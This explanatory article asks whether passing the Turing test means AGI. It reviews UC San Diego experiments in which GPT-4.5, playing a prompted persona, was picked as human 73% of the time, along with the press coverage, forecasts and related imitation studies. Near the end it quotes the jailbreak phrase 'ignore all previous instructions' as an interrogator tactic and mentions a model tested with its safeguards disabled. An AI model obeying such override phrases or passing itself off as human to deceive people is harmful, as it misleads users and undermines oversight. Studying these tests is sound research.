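# Does passing the Turing test mean a system has reached artificial general intelligence?

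## The claim, its two terms and how it spread

Passing the Turing test does not mean that a machine has reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), though some people mistakenly believe it does. The test is a text-only game in which a machine tries to pass as a human, while AGI means AI that matches or exceeds humans across most or all cognitive tasks. A pass shows that people who talked to the machine, for a certain time and under certain rules, could not reliably tell it from a person. This demonstrates only one ability, which is not enough to establish AGI.

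The question stopped being hypothetical when Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists at the University of California (UC) San Diego, ran Turing tests on large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones, Rathi and colleagues, 2025), which first circulated in 2024, reported that people judged OpenAI's GPT-4 to be human 54% of the time. A stricter experiment followed in March 2025, and the journal PNAS published it in May 2026. In that experiment, people picked a later model, GPT-4.5, as the human 73% of the time when it had instructions on what character to play, according to UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*.

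### Turing's game and his forecast

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the British mathematician Alan Turing (1950) started from a party game. An interrogator in a separate room questions a man and a woman, known only as X and Y, and must say which is which. The man tries to make the interrogator answer wrongly, while the woman tries to help, and Turing thought her best strategy was probably to tell the truth. The answers are typed, ideally over a teleprinter, so that the interrogator can't hear their voices. Turing then put a machine in the man's place and asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often as before.

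Later in the paper a man takes the woman's part, which gives the game now known as the Turing test. An interrogator questions a machine and a human, and tries to pick the human. Turing called the players being questioned "witnesses", and researchers still do. With two witnesses, the game is a three-party test. In a two-party test, the interrogator talks to a single witness and says whether it is a human or a machine. Richard Glover, in The Skeptic's *The Turing test is no longer fit for purpose* (2026), considers the two-party version weaker.

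Turing wanted the text-only channel to separate intellectual capacities from physical ones, and he thought that questions and answers could cover almost any field of human endeavour. In his sample dialogue, the interrogator asks for a sonnet on the Forth Bridge, and the witness declines ("I never could write poetry"). The interrogator also sets a sum, which the witness gets wrong by a hundred after a pause of half a minute, and a chess endgame. An interrogator may therefore ask about a wide range of subjects, but the rules don't require it.

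The paper also contains the number that people quote most. Turing believed that in about fifty years computers would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of making the right identification after five minutes of questioning, so the machine would fool the interrogator at least 30% of the time. He worded this as a belief about computing at the end of the century, though many later writers have treated it as the pass mark. His standard for the game itself is whether the interrogator errs as often with the machine as when the players are a man and a woman, and he put no figure on it. Jones, in an interview for Popular Science's *ChatGPT passed the Turing Test. Now what?*, said that Turing "is not laying out a methodology".

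The figure is also easy to mistake for its opposite. Turing's 70% is the share of interrogators who get the answer right, whereas GPT-4.5's 73% is the share who got it wrong. Tom Hawking, in Popular Science, set Turing's forecast beside a model "that does indeed fool people 70% of the time", as though the two percentages matched. The interrogators in San Diego were right 27% of the time, far below the 70% maximum in Turing's forecast.

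### What AGI means

AGI has no single agreed definition or test. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) lists the imitation game alongside psychometric tests, a coffee-making test, an employment test and many newer benchmarks. Definitions of AGI tend to include breadth of capability. The "Levels of AGI" framework, from researchers at Google DeepMind, rates breadth separately from performance, so a system can perform superbly and still count as narrow.

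A second definition comes from four other scholars at UC San Diego: Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen (not the Bergen of the Turing test experiments) and David Danks. According to Erika Johnson's University of California article about their Comment in *Nature*, they ask for breadth, meaning abilities across domains such as mathematics, language, science, practical reasoning and creative work, and for depth, meaning strong performance within each.

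A five-minute chat does not sample ability in this way. It covers only the topics the interrogator raises, and a witness can do well on a topic without showing any skill at it. For example, when Turing's interrogator asks for a sonnet, declining is a natural human reply and a sound move in the game, but it does not show whether the witness can write poetry.

### What the coverage claimed

An experiment can show that a model passed a Turing test. It takes further argument to conclude that the model is therefore as intelligent as a person, or that it is therefore AGI. Those two conclusions also differ slightly, since no individual person can do every cognitive task.

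Many headlines claimed only that a model had passed the Turing test. One was Live Science's *GPT-4.5 is the first AI model to pass an authentic Turing test*, and the article itself said that winning the game is no indication of true human-like intelligence. In *Study Shows AI Can Pass The Turing Test More Reliably Than Humans*, written for the technology site BGR, Bradley (2026) also cautioned that the model's success might rest on steering it towards a particular conversational style rather than on general intelligence.

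Other articles implied human-level intelligence through their description of the test. Discover's *ChatGPT4.5 Crosses The Turing Test Threshold* announced that a machine had at last passed as human in Turing's "famous test of intelligence". Rao (2026), in *AI has passed the Turing test*, an article for The Week, said that two models had passed and that the test determines whether a machine can "show the same intelligence as a human being", a phrase Rao took from The Independent. Together, these two statements imply that the models are as intelligent as a person, without Rao having to argue for it.

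Some articles presented both the inference that passing the test means AGI and the denial of it. The Independent's *AI model passes Turing Test ‘better than a human’* introduced the test as a barometer of whether AI can match human intelligence, then reported that a pass does not mean human-level intelligence, "also known as artificial general intelligence". This wording equates human-level intelligence with AGI, which is part of the confusion. Shein (2025), in *OpenAI Model Fools People Into Thinking It’s Human 73% of Exchanges* for the trade site eWeek, wrote that GPT-4.5 had "definitively beaten" the test, then cited researchers who do not accept that such a result amounts to AGI.

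The most direct denial came from Zena Assaad, an engineering lecturer at the Australian National University, in *ChatGPT just passed the Turing test* (2025). The rest of the headline denies that AI has therefore caught up with human intelligence. Assaad concluded in the article, written for The Conversation and republished by Stuff, that it was safe to call GPT-4.5 less intelligent than humans.

Johnson's article comes closest to linking a pass with AGI. Johnson opens by asking whether AI will ever reason and learn at a human level, credits Turing with asking this first, describes his game and adds that "that future is here". The article then places the 73% result next to the conclusion of Chen and colleagues that current LLMs already constitute AGI. A hurried reader could easily think the conclusion is based on that result. The four scholars rely on much more evidence, and adequate conversation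 is only the lowest tier in their scheme.

Reactions on social media seem to have been less restrained. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *AI has (sort of) passed the Turing Test*, described X as "filled with tweets" about the new study and replied that he hardly thought it meant anything was "over". His account is good evidence of widespread excitement, but weaker evidence of how many posts mentioned AGI in particular.

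Nobody seems to have counted how common the inference is. Glover writes that most people who know Turing's name take the test to show whether a computer has reached human-level intelligence. In *Imitating human intelligence*, a University of Sussex opinion piece, Julie Weeds says that "many would say" ChatGPT has passed and that human-level intelligence has arrived. Both writers are well placed to form these impressions, but impressions do not show that most coverage equated a pass with AGI. None of the headlines quoted above about the San Diego result mentions AGI.

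The most prominent announcements of AGI were not based on the Turing test. In September 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang said that "AGI has arrived", and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said much the same. The AGI Society pointed out that neither named a definition, a test or a threshold. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* describes the dispute that followed over benchmark scores and how OpenAI had obtained them.

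### Why the link seemed natural

Turing contributed to the confusion by offering the game as a replacement for the question "Can machines think?", which he thought "too meaningless to deserve discussion". A reader who remembers only the replacement will naturally take a pass to mean that a machine can think. Turing also expected that by the end of the century people would speak of thinking machines without expecting to be contradicted.

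The game also rests on an argument, which Hawking sets out in steps. People cannot look into each other's minds, yet they accept each other as intelligent because of how others behave. If a machine's behaviour is indistinguishable from a person's, they should be ready to draw the same conclusion about the machine. This argument is only as strong as the sample of behaviour, and people usually judge one another on much more than five minutes of typing.

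Umang Bhatt and co-authors argued in *Science* in 2026 that the Turing test's focus on human-like intelligence still influences discussion of AGI. Researchers had largely abandoned the test as a formal benchmark years earlier, according to *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026), an announcement from CHIA, a Cambridge research centre.

Forecasters strengthened the link by writing Turing tests into their definitions. The best-known case is a $20,000 bet between the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who holds that a computer will pass by 2029, and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor, who holds that none will. In the rules, Kurzweil (2002), in *A Wager on the Turing Test*, states outright that a computer which judges cannot reliably unmask has demonstrated human-level intelligence. But the pass in question is a demanding one. Kurzweil noted that Turing had left open the length of the questioning and the sophistication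 of the judges, and the rules fill the gap:

- Three judges each interview four candidates, one computer and three humans, for two hours apiece, which makes 24 hours of interviews in all.
- The computer must convince at least two of the three judges that it is human.
- Each judge also ranks the candidates from least to most human, and the computer's median rank must equal or beat that of at least two of the three humans.

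Each judge thus spends two hours with the computer, 24 times Turing's five minutes. The San Diego experiments, with chats of five or 15 minutes, did not meet these conditions. Barnett (2020), in *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, put the wager to users of the forecasting site Metaculus. The question closes at the end of 2029, and forecasters have given an 85% chance that an AI will pass by then.

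Metaculus also has questions about when AGI will arrive, which include a Turing test as one of several requirements. The easier question, on "weakly general" AI, requires a single unified system to meet four criteria. It must pass a Turing test of the type that would win the silver award of the Loebner Prize, a chatbot contest, and score at least 90% on the Winograd Schema Challenge, a set of sentences whose ambiguous pronouns take common sense to resolve. It must also reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college admission exam, and learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from less than 100 hours of play. Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) reports a post in which Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, counted three of the four as reportedly met: the Turing test by GPT-4.5, the Winograd sentences by GPT-3 and the SAT by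 GPT-4. Those are three different models, but the question requires one system to meet all four criteria.

A harder Metaculus question requires a two-hour adversarial test in which participants can exchange images and audio files as well as text, and it also sets other tasks. *When will the first general AI system be devised*, on the forecasting site Manifold, copies this question. In the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *Large language models pass the Turing test*, one reader of the San Diego study conceded that AI had passed the test as Turing defined it, but kept the stricter Metaculus version as the useful sign of AGI.

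### Eugene Goostman

The same headline had circulated in 2014, eleven years earlier. A chatbot named Eugene Goostman, which played a 13-year-old boy from Ukraine, fooled enough judges in five-minute conversations for its backers to announce a pass. The threshold was 30%, a figure taken by inverting Turing's forecast, which was now treated as a pass mark. Marcus recalls the claim that the victory marked "a milestone in computing history". He had tried the program at the time and found its replies largely canned. When it could not answer properly, which was most of the time, it changed the subject, asked a question or made a joke, and its persona as a foreign teenager excused its other failings. He judges that it contributed nothing of lasting value to AI.

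Goostman is a clear case of a system that met a version of the test but that nobody could seriously credit with general intelligence. It also did not win Kurzweil the bet. The Daily Dot explained that five-minute chats and a 30% success rate fell well short of the rules. Kurzweil was unimpressed, and *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) reports that he did not claim victory and expected a long period of dubious announcements that a computer had passed.

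## What the controlled experiments did and found

The San Diego researchers ran controlled experiments, whereas Eugene Goostman's backers had relied on a contest and a borrowed pass mark. The researchers assigned players to games at random. They also registered their predictions and analyses in advance, so they could not choose a flattering interpretation after seeing the data.

### The two-party study

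For the study first circulated in 2024, Jones and colleagues recruited 500 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. About 100 were human witnesses, and the others were interrogators. Each interrogator questioned one witness, which was a person, GPT-4, the older GPT-3.5 or ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s. Everyone played once. The interrogator sent the first message, then the two players took turns, and messages were limited to 300 characters. After five minutes at most, the interrogator said whether the witness was a human or an AI, how confident they were, and why.

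The researchers gave both GPT models a persona prompt, with instructions on which character to play and how to write. They adapted it from the prompt that had done best in an exploratory study, with a pass rate of 49.7% over 855 games. They also delayed the machines' replies according to their length, because superhuman typing speed would reveal that a witness was a machine. They excluded 32 people who said they had used the website before.

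Interrogators judged GPT-4 to be human in 54% of its games, GPT-3.5 in 50% and ELIZA in 22%. They judged the real humans to be human in 67% of games and mistook them for machines in the other third.

Jones and colleagues said that GPT-4 had passed because its pass rate did not differ significantly from 50%, the rate expected if interrogators guessed at random. They thought the 30% threshold that other writers take from Turing's forecast was arbitrary. Their estimate of GPT-4's pass rate was imprecise because it came from only 100 games. The 95% credible interval, which very probably contains the true rate, ran from 44% to 63%.

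GPT-4 also did worse than the humans, with a pass rate of 54% against their 67%. The gap is statistically significant (p = 0.017): if GPT-4 and the humans were equally convincing, a gap this large would turn up less than 2% of the time. The researchers had expected GPT-4 to beat GPT-3.5 but found no significant difference between them. GPT-4 was much more capable at most other tasks, so this was an early sign that pass rates do not closely follow general ability.

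Jones and colleagues later repeated the experiment with undergraduates and gave the same prompt to GPT-4o, a newer OpenAI model. GPT-4o's pass rate was 77%, slightly higher than the 71% for human witnesses. Even so, the researchers claimed only that a machine had passed "on some interpretations".

### The three-party study

The next experiment was closer to Turing's original game. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) gave each interrogator a split screen, with one witness on each side, and up to five minutes to pick the human.

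They ran the experiment first with 126 psychology undergraduates at UC San Diego, who received course credit, and then repeated it with 158 Prolific workers. Each person played eight rounds, four as interrogator and four as witness, in random order. In the four rounds as interrogator, a player met four machines:

- GPT-4.5 with the persona prompt.
- LLaMa-3.1-405B, a large model from Meta, with the same prompt.
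- One of those two models without the persona. Its shorter prompt said only that it was in a Turing test and should convince the interrogator that it was human, and gave some background information.
- A weaker comparison, either ELIZA or GPT-4o without the persona.

After exclusions, Jones and Bergen analysed 1,023 games. Conversations had a median of eight messages in 4.2 minutes. The table gives each machine's win rate, the share of its games in which the interrogator picked it as the human.

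| Machine | Persona prompt | Undergraduates | Prolific workers | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Yes | 69.2% (74 of 107) | 75.5% (111 of 147) | 72.8% (185 of 254) |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | Yes | 45.4% (49 of 108) | 64.7% (90 of 139) | 56.3% (139 of 247) |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | No | 26.4% (14 of 53) | 47.1% (33 of 70) | 38.2% (47 of 123) |
| GPT-4.5 | No | 27.7% (18 of 65) | 42.1% (32 of 76) | 35.5% (50 of 141) |
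| ELIZA | No | 18.3% (11 of 60) | 27.4% (20 of 73) | 23.3% (31 of 133) |
| GPT-4o | No | 16.7% (9 of 54) | 25.4% (18 of 71) | 21.6% (27 of 125) |

The headline figure of 73% combines the two groups: (111 + 74) / (147 + 107) = 185 / 254 = 72.8%. Interrogators chose the real person in the other 69 games, or about 27%, compared with nearly two-thirds of games when the same model had no persona prompt.

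All six machines did worse against the undergraduates. Jones and Bergen suggest that students could draw on things they had in common, such as current slang and where to eat lunch on campus. This may have mattered for LLaMa, which won well over half its games with Prolific workers but slightly under half with students. Students still picked GPT-4.5 as the human over their fellow students more than two-thirds of the time.

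### Why 54% and 73% are not on one scale

The two headline figures, a 54% pass rate and a 73% win rate, measure different things, so the gap between them doesn't by itself show progress.

In a two-party test, interrogators judge humans and machines in separate games, so their pass rates don't limit each other. GPT-4 passed 54% of the time and humans 67%, which adds up to 121%. An interrogator who judged every witness to be human would give both a pass rate of 100%. In a three-party test, each game has one winner, so the machine's win rate and the human's must add up to 100%.

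A 50% pass rate means different things in the two-party and three-party games. Giunti (2025), in *ChatGPT-4 in the Turing Test*, accepts both formats as valid but distinguishes an absolute criterion from a relative one. The absolute criterion is a 50% rate in the three-party game, where interrogators would be picking the machine as often as the person. The relative criterion suits the two-party game. It compares the machine's pass rate with that of real humans, which may be well above or below 50%. By the relative criterion, GPT-4 failed in 2024 and GPT-4o passed with the students.

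The studies can be roughly compared by how often interrogators were right. In the two-party study of GPT-4, they would have been right in (67 + 46) / 2 = 56.5% of games if they had met people and GPT-4 equally often. The same calculation for GPT-4o and the students gives (71 + 23) / 2 = 47%. In the three-party study, interrogators were right 27% of the time against GPT-4.5. The comparison is only rough because an interrogator with two witnesses can compare them directly instead of relying on a mental picture of how people chat.

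### The difficulty of proving no difference

It is hard to show statistically that people can't tell a machine from a human, because a win rate near 50% is ambiguous. The machine might be a very good imitator, the interrogators might have been guessing without paying attention, or there might have been too few games to reveal a real difference.

If the interrogators had been guessing, ELIZA would have won about half its games too. But its win rate was significantly below 50% in both groups, so the interrogators could detect at least one machine. In both studies, the researchers counted a model as passing only if its win rate was not significantly below 50% while ELIZA's was.

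The ELIZA check is useful but fairly coarse, because an experiment that can expose such a crude program may still miss a subtler difference. For example, GPT-4.5 without the persona won 42% of its 76 games among Prolific workers. That was not significantly below 50%, so it would have passed on those data alone. It clearly failed with the undergraduates, and Jones and Bergen do not count it as a robust pass. LLaMa's result with the persona is also uncertain among the undergraduates. It won 49 of 108 games, which gives a simple 95% confidence interval of about 36% to 55%, so the students may have had a modest ability to detect it.

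This difficulty does not apply to GPT-4.5 with the persona. Its win rate was significantly above 50% in both groups, so there is a difference in the machine's favour and no need to prove the absence of one.

This result is puzzling because interrogators who reversed all their verdicts would have found the human 73% of the time. In *The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever*, Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria (2025) argue that a machine should never outperform humans at being human, and that interrogators scoring below 50% are a sign of a badly run experiment. They were discussing the two-party study, but their point applies more strongly to the 73% result. Jones and Bergen reply that real people also vary in how human they seem. If two people competed as witnesses, interrogators might well favour one of them consistently. This is a reasonable answer, but it means the winner is the witness who best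 fits the interrogator's expectations, which is not quite the same as being indistinguishable from a person.

### Earlier three-party tests

Older models had done far worse in three-party tests. In *The Imitation Game According To Turing*, Temtsin, Proudfoot and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4-Turbo at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand, with no time limit. All but one of the 37 interrogators (97%) identified the machine. The researchers also ran Turing's original party game, with a man and a woman as witnesses, to measure the error rate Turing had set as the standard. Interrogators got 16 of those 37 games right (43%), which does not differ significantly from chance. This supports using 50% as the bar in a three-party test, and GPT-4-Turbo fell far short of it.

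Rahimov and colleagues also describe ten games over WhatsApp, each about seven minutes long, in which interrogators identified ChatGPT-4 nine times. They note that ten games are too few for a firm conclusion.

It is hard to say how much of the change since then is due to better models. Temtsin and colleagues told GPT-4-Turbo to answer "in formal language", nearly the opposite of the San Diego persona. Their interrogators came to a laboratory, rehearsed the procedure with a dummy chatbot and answered a question to confirm that they understood their role, so they may have been more careful than the San Diego interrogators. They caught GPT-4-Turbo 97% of the time, while the San Diego interrogators caught ELIZA, a far simpler program, only 77% of the time.

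Game length is the most obvious difference, but it may not be the most important. The New Zealand games against the machine lasted about 14 minutes on average, and the study's analysis found that game length had no significant effect on whether the interrogator was right. Rahimov and colleagues nevertheless cite the study as evidence that longer conversations improve detection, and Temtsin and colleagues argue that a five-minute limit discourages interrogators from probing further.

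### Objections to the design

Marcus thinks the San Diego researchers made the test artificially easy to pass, and credits the researcher Toby Ord with quickly spotting problems in its details. Marcus argues that a machine that fools many people for a short time might not be able to fool a trained judge for hours. Rahimov and colleagues add that the interrogators got no bonus for correct answers and therefore had little reason to try hard.

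Jones and Bergen addressed the complaint about time with a further experiment, in which 205 Prolific participants played 396 games of 15 minutes each. Interrogators could not end a game early, and the median conversation grew to 22 messages. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so GPT-5 took its place, with the same persona prompt. The results were:

- GPT-5 won 89 of 150 games (59%).
- LLaMa-3.1-405B won 84 of 151 (56%).
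- ELIZA won 16 of 95 (17%).

Both large models passed again, and GPT-5's win rate was marginally above chance. This is good evidence that the original result did not depend on interrogators having only five minutes.

Longer games may still have helped interrogators a little. Among Prolific workers, LLaMa's win rate was 65% in the five-minute games and 56% in the 15-minute games, while ELIZA's fell from 27% to 17%. Neither drop is large enough to rule out chance. In the five-minute games, interrogators who talked for longer were also significantly better at spotting LLaMa. But the number of messages made no difference to accuracy in the 15-minute games, so there is no clear trend to extrapolate to games of an hour or more.

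Turing might not have shared the complaint about untrained judges. Temtsin and colleagues quote his 1952 remark that the interrogator "should not be expert" about machines, and for that reason they excluded computer science and philosophy students from their own machine games. A test with ordinary judges is therefore a fair version of Turing's game, but it is weaker evidence of general intelligence than a test with judges who know where models tend to fail. Jones and Bergen found that people who said they knew more about LLMs, or used chatbots more often, were no better at identifying them. However, they did not recruit a group of experts, and someone who knows more than the average student or Prolific worker is not necessarily an expert.

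The effect of incentives is harder to assess. Rahimov and colleagues ran a dual-chat test on Amazon Mechanical Turk, another site for paid online tasks. Players earned 50 cents for taking part, and the interrogator and human witness both earned another 50 cents if the interrogator was right. The researchers gave players instructions only for their own role and used a short quiz to screen out inattentive players. Against a model with a human-like persona, 22 of 31 interrogators were right (71%). In a simpler two-minute test with one witness and no bonus, 18 of 41 were right (44%).

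This comparison does not show that the bonus caused the difference in results. The two tests also differed in length, format and screening, and accuracy in a one-witness test can't be compared directly with accuracy in a two-witness test. The model was Llama 3.2 1B, which has about a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), while the LLaMa model in San Diego has 405 billion. A small model's failure under these conditions is weak evidence of how GPT-4.5 would have done.

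Rahimov and colleagues make other criticisms that the 15-minute games do not resolve. Players in San Diego acted as both interrogator and witness and read the instructions for both roles together, which could have confused them. Accuracy also fell as players completed more games, although practice should have improved it. In the published version, Jones and Bergen report that the number of games played had a significant effect among Prolific workers but not among undergraduates. Players also mistook ELIZA for a human in almost a quarter of games, which suggests that some were careless, although others gave specific reasons for their choice, such as ELIZA's rudeness.

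Jones and Bergen propose several ways to make the test stricter: sessions of an hour or more, judges with expertise in AI or psychology, and rewards for correct answers. Judges could also be trained, since players in the five-minute three-party games never learned whether their verdicts were right and so had little chance to improve.

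## What the prompts, transcripts and judges' reasons show

Stricter rules would show whether GPT-4.5 could still win against better interrogators, but not why it won against the ones in the study. Jones and Bergen already collected evidence on why it won. They ran the same models with and without the persona prompt, kept the transcripts and asked interrogators to explain each verdict.

### The persona prompt

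The prompt told the model to play a shy 19-year-old who was into gaming and internet culture. The character wrote very short replies, used some slang and didn't know much. Jones and Bergen chose this prompt after it did best in an exploratory study of five prompts and seven LLMs.

Without the persona, GPT-4.5's win rate fell from 73% to 36%, and LLaMa's fell from 56% to 38%. The shorter prompt still included the instructions that human players had read, details of the interface, news from after the model's training, and facts that the players would have in common, such as the pay for Prolific workers or the psychology courses then offered at UC San Diego. Lack of information therefore does not explain the drop. The persona prompt added a character and a way of writing. GPT-4.5 gained 37 percentage points from this description of how to behave, which did not improve its mathematics or reasoning.

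The choice of model still mattered. With the same persona, GPT-4.5 won far more often than LLaMa, so playing the part well takes some skill. Without a persona, the two models won about equally often. A newer model does not necessarily play better. In the 15-minute games, GPT-5 did only slightly better than LLaMa, a model from 2024, and the difference was well within what chance could produce.

Jones and Bergen reject the objection that the people who wrote the prompt passed the test, rather than the model. They argue that every AI system needs instructions of some kind, and that ELIZA also runs on rules that a person wrote. An LLM with no prompt would fail for a trivial reason, by admitting that it was an AI. Developers could also train the same behaviour into a model so that it needed no prompt, but Jones and Bergen think this would not change the conclusion.

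This is a good defence of the claim that the models passed, but a concession in the same paper matters more for the question of AGI. The models failed with a prompt that told them they were in a Turing test and gave them useful background, and Jones and Bergen conclude that even very capable models "cannot easily infer" which behaviour will seem human. A system that matched people across most cognitive tasks should be able to work out that short, casual replies would help, but GPT-4.5 and LLaMa needed a person to work that out for them. The 15-minute games did not include a version without the persona, so whether GPT-5 could have managed alone is unknown.

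Jones and Bergen also leave open how much their results depend on this particular prompt. Their earlier work suggested that many different prompts do reasonably well.

### Did ELIZA beat ChatGPT?

GPT-4o won 21.6% of its games without the persona prompt, and ELIZA won 23.3%, which is not a significant difference. Marcus wrote that without the prompt ChatGPT "gets beaten by ELIZA". This is literally true of GPT-4o but overstates the result. The two programs played against people rather than each other, and it is fairer to call their scores a tie. GPT-4.5, the model in the headlines, won 35.5% without a persona.

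GPT-4.5's lead over ELIZA, however, was not statistically significant among either the undergraduates or the Prolific workers. If the two groups are combined, a simple comparison of GPT-4.5's 50 wins in 141 games with ELIZA's 31 in 133 gives a p-value of about 0.03, but this ignores that each person played several games.

ELIZA can't summarise an article or write a computer program, and GPT-4o can do both, so a good measure of general intelligence would not show even a tie between them.

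The interrogators' comments help to explain the tie. One person who picked ELIZA called it "sarcastic", and another did not think an AI would be "so rude". Both expected an AI to be polite, and ELIZA wasn't. Jones and Bergen accept that some interrogators may have been gullible or inattentive, but they think such comments reveal assumptions about how humans and AI systems behave. The interrogators were not simply choosing the witness who seemed more intelligent. GPT-4o's fluent and obliging manner may have counted against it, because many people expect that from a chatbot.

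Marcus argues that the importance of the persona shows success is still largely "about the tricks". Jones and Bergen find partial support for this in the interrogators' attention to style. But they reply that a machine in a three-party test must seem more human than half of the real people it meets, and that superficial tricks alone can't achieve this. They are probably right, since slang would not make a program seem human if it could not follow the conversation. But the human witnesses can follow it too, so once a machine can, style may decide who wins. GPT-4.5's results with and without the persona fit that explanation.

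### What the interrogators asked and noticed

Jones and Bergen classified what interrogators did in each game. A game could fall into several categories.

| What the interrogator did | Share of games |
|---|---|
| Made small talk, for example about the witness's day or job | 61% |
| Asked about opinions, emotions, humour or experiences | 50% |
| Asked directly whether the witness was human | 19% |
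| Tested awareness of the situation, such as the weather or the game's interface | 13% |
| Tested knowledge or reasoning, including current events | 12% |

In about seven out of eight games, the interrogator asked no questions that tested knowledge or reasoning, such as the sum or the chess endgame in Turing's sample dialogue.

The interrogators' reasons for their verdicts follow the same pattern. The most common kind, at 27%, concerned linguistic style, such as a typo or more "humanly" language. Another 23% concerned the flow of the conversation, such as a witness who kept avoiding questions. Many interrogators reported only a gut feeling. Knowledge and reasoning came up much less often.

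In *A moral Turing test*, a paper on Google DeepMind's publications site, participants read justifications for moral and non-moral choices and tried to tell whether a human or an LLM had written each one. They did better than chance, but their accuracy stayed below 75%. Text length, typos and first-person pronouns all affected their guesses.

In San Diego, verdicts tended to be most accurate when interrogators based them on how a witness handled questions or on something the witness did not know. One interrogator judged a witness to be human because "they didn't know something that any AI should know". This is a problem for treating the test as a measure of AGI, because AGI implies broad knowledge, but a machine that shows too much knowledge is easier to identify. The persona prompt addressed this by giving GPT-4.5 a character who knew little.

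Interrogators were most accurate when they typed something strange, such as random letters, or tried a "jailbreak", a message meant to override the model's instructions (for example, "ignore all previous instructions"). Few people tried either. Jones and Bergen can't say whether these methods worked or whether the interrogators who used them were already more skilled. Questions about the weather or human experiences were among the least useful. Models are trained on a lot of text about being in love or feeling the wind on one's face, so such answers may be easy for them to imitate.

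The undergraduates asked more questions about logic and mathematics than the Prolific workers, who more often asked about emotions or invited the witness to say something taboo. The students' choice of questions may have helped them a little, but it doesn't explain their better results, because they were more accurate than the workers with all but one of the strategies.

Jones and Bergen suggest that people no longer regard reasoning as a sign of being human, because computers have become so good at logic and arithmetic. Interrogators may now look for social intelligence instead, as the hardest thing for machines to imitate. The games therefore tested some intelligence. Getting a joke and responding suitably to someone's mood are cognitive abilities, and GPT-4.5 needed some of them to win, but they are only a small part of what AGI would require.

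### How a machine can seem more human than people

Interrogators relied on such clues, which helps explain how GPT-4.5 could beat real people at seeming human. Jones and Bergen describe an interrogator as comparing each witness with two mental pictures, one of how people chat and one of how AI chats. A machine can therefore win by fitting the first picture better than a real person does, or by fitting the second less well.

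The human witnesses had no persona prompt. Jones and Bergen say that people might have matched GPT-4.5 if they too had played an introverted 19-year-old who used slang. They did not test this, but it is a reasonable suggestion, because GPT-4.5's persona had already done well with interrogators.

GPT-4.5's win rate could therefore fall without any change in its general intelligence. For example, if people came to associate slang and very short replies with chatbots, the persona might stop working.

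### A wider study of imitation

*Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap* (Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues, *Nature Human Behaviour*, October 26, 2026) is a much larger study that separates imitation from performance more directly. An earlier version, *Can Machines Imitate Humans?* (September 2025), describes the design and findings in detail.

The researchers collected 36,499 answers from 636 people and 37 AI models on three language tasks (writing image captions, associating words and holding a conversation) and three vision tasks (naming the main colour in an image, listing objects in it and predicting where people would look). They then ran 72,191 trials with 1,916 human judges and ten AI judges. In most trials, a judge saw one answer or one finished conversation and decided whether it came from a human or a machine. The researchers call these tests "Turing-like"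 because the judges did not ask the questions themselves.

They summarised the results with a measure called imitation detectability:

detectability = ½ × (share of human answers judged human + share of machine answers judged machine)

A score of 1 means judges were always right, and 0.5 means they did no better than chance. For conversation, judges correctly identified 66% of human contributions and 47% of machine contributions, which gives an average score of about 0.57. Captions also scored 0.57, and word associations scored 0.53. The machines were therefore close to passing all three language tests.

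In their abstract, Zhang and colleagues describe the correlation between imitation and standard performance measures as "minimal", without giving a coefficient. They compared the two directly only for image captions, which they scored with BLEU and CIDEr, two standard measures of how closely a machine's caption matches human-written ones. The model GIT had a higher captioning score than BLIP, but BLIP imitated people better. BLIP and a third model, OFA, imitated people about equally well despite different captioning scores.

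A system can also have both abilities. In the object task, Detectron had excellent standard scores and was also the best imitator, fooling judges 49% of the time against 35% for the runner-up. The study is therefore better evidence that imitation and performance can diverge than that they always do. Captioning scores also measure only a narrow kind of performance, and Zhang and colleagues say they did not set out to evaluate intelligence.

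They explain the difference with the example of a photograph in which people mistake a mostly hidden dog for a wolf. A machine that also answers "wolf" is wrong, but it imitates people better than one that correctly answers "dog".

The study also found that BlenderBot, a chatbot much weaker than GPT-4.5, could seem more human than people. Judges labelled it human 67% of the time when they read conversations between AI systems, but labelled people human only 64% of the time when they read conversations between two people. BlenderBot fitted the judges' expectations, yet of the language models in the conversation task, it was the easiest for a simple computer classifier to detect. When BlenderBot talked with people, judges labelled it human 49% of the time.

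The 33 AI experts who took the language tests were better than other judges at recognising machine answers but no better at recognising human ones. This fits Jones and Bergen's account, since someone can have a more accurate idea of how AI writes without having a better idea of how people write.

Zhang and colleagues also ran a live test closer to Turing's game, in which a judge questioned a person and GPT-3.5-Turbo. The judges were right every time. The model's refusals sometimes identified it as an AI, and it discussed advanced chemistry and physics with suspicious ease. Differences in the length and timing of replies may also have exposed it. In the San Diego two-party study, interrogators had judged GPT-3.5 human half the time when it had a persona prompt. The formats differ, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but the contrast suggests that a model's instructions can greatly affect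 whether it passes as human.

The researchers then tried LLaMA-3-70B with its safeguards disabled. In 188 trials with 28 judges, accuracy was no longer perfect. Because both the model and the safeguards had changed, the result doesn't show how much each contributed.

### What Jones and Bergen conclude

Much of this evidence fits Jones and Bergen's interpretation of their own results, which is that the game measures humanlikeness and is "not a direct test of intelligence". When Turing wrote his paper, a lack of intelligence may have seemed the main thing that would distinguish a machine from a person, so a test of humanlikeness would also have tested intelligence. Machines have since become good at mathematics and chess, and other differences from people now stand out more, so intelligence alone is no longer enough to make a machine seem human.

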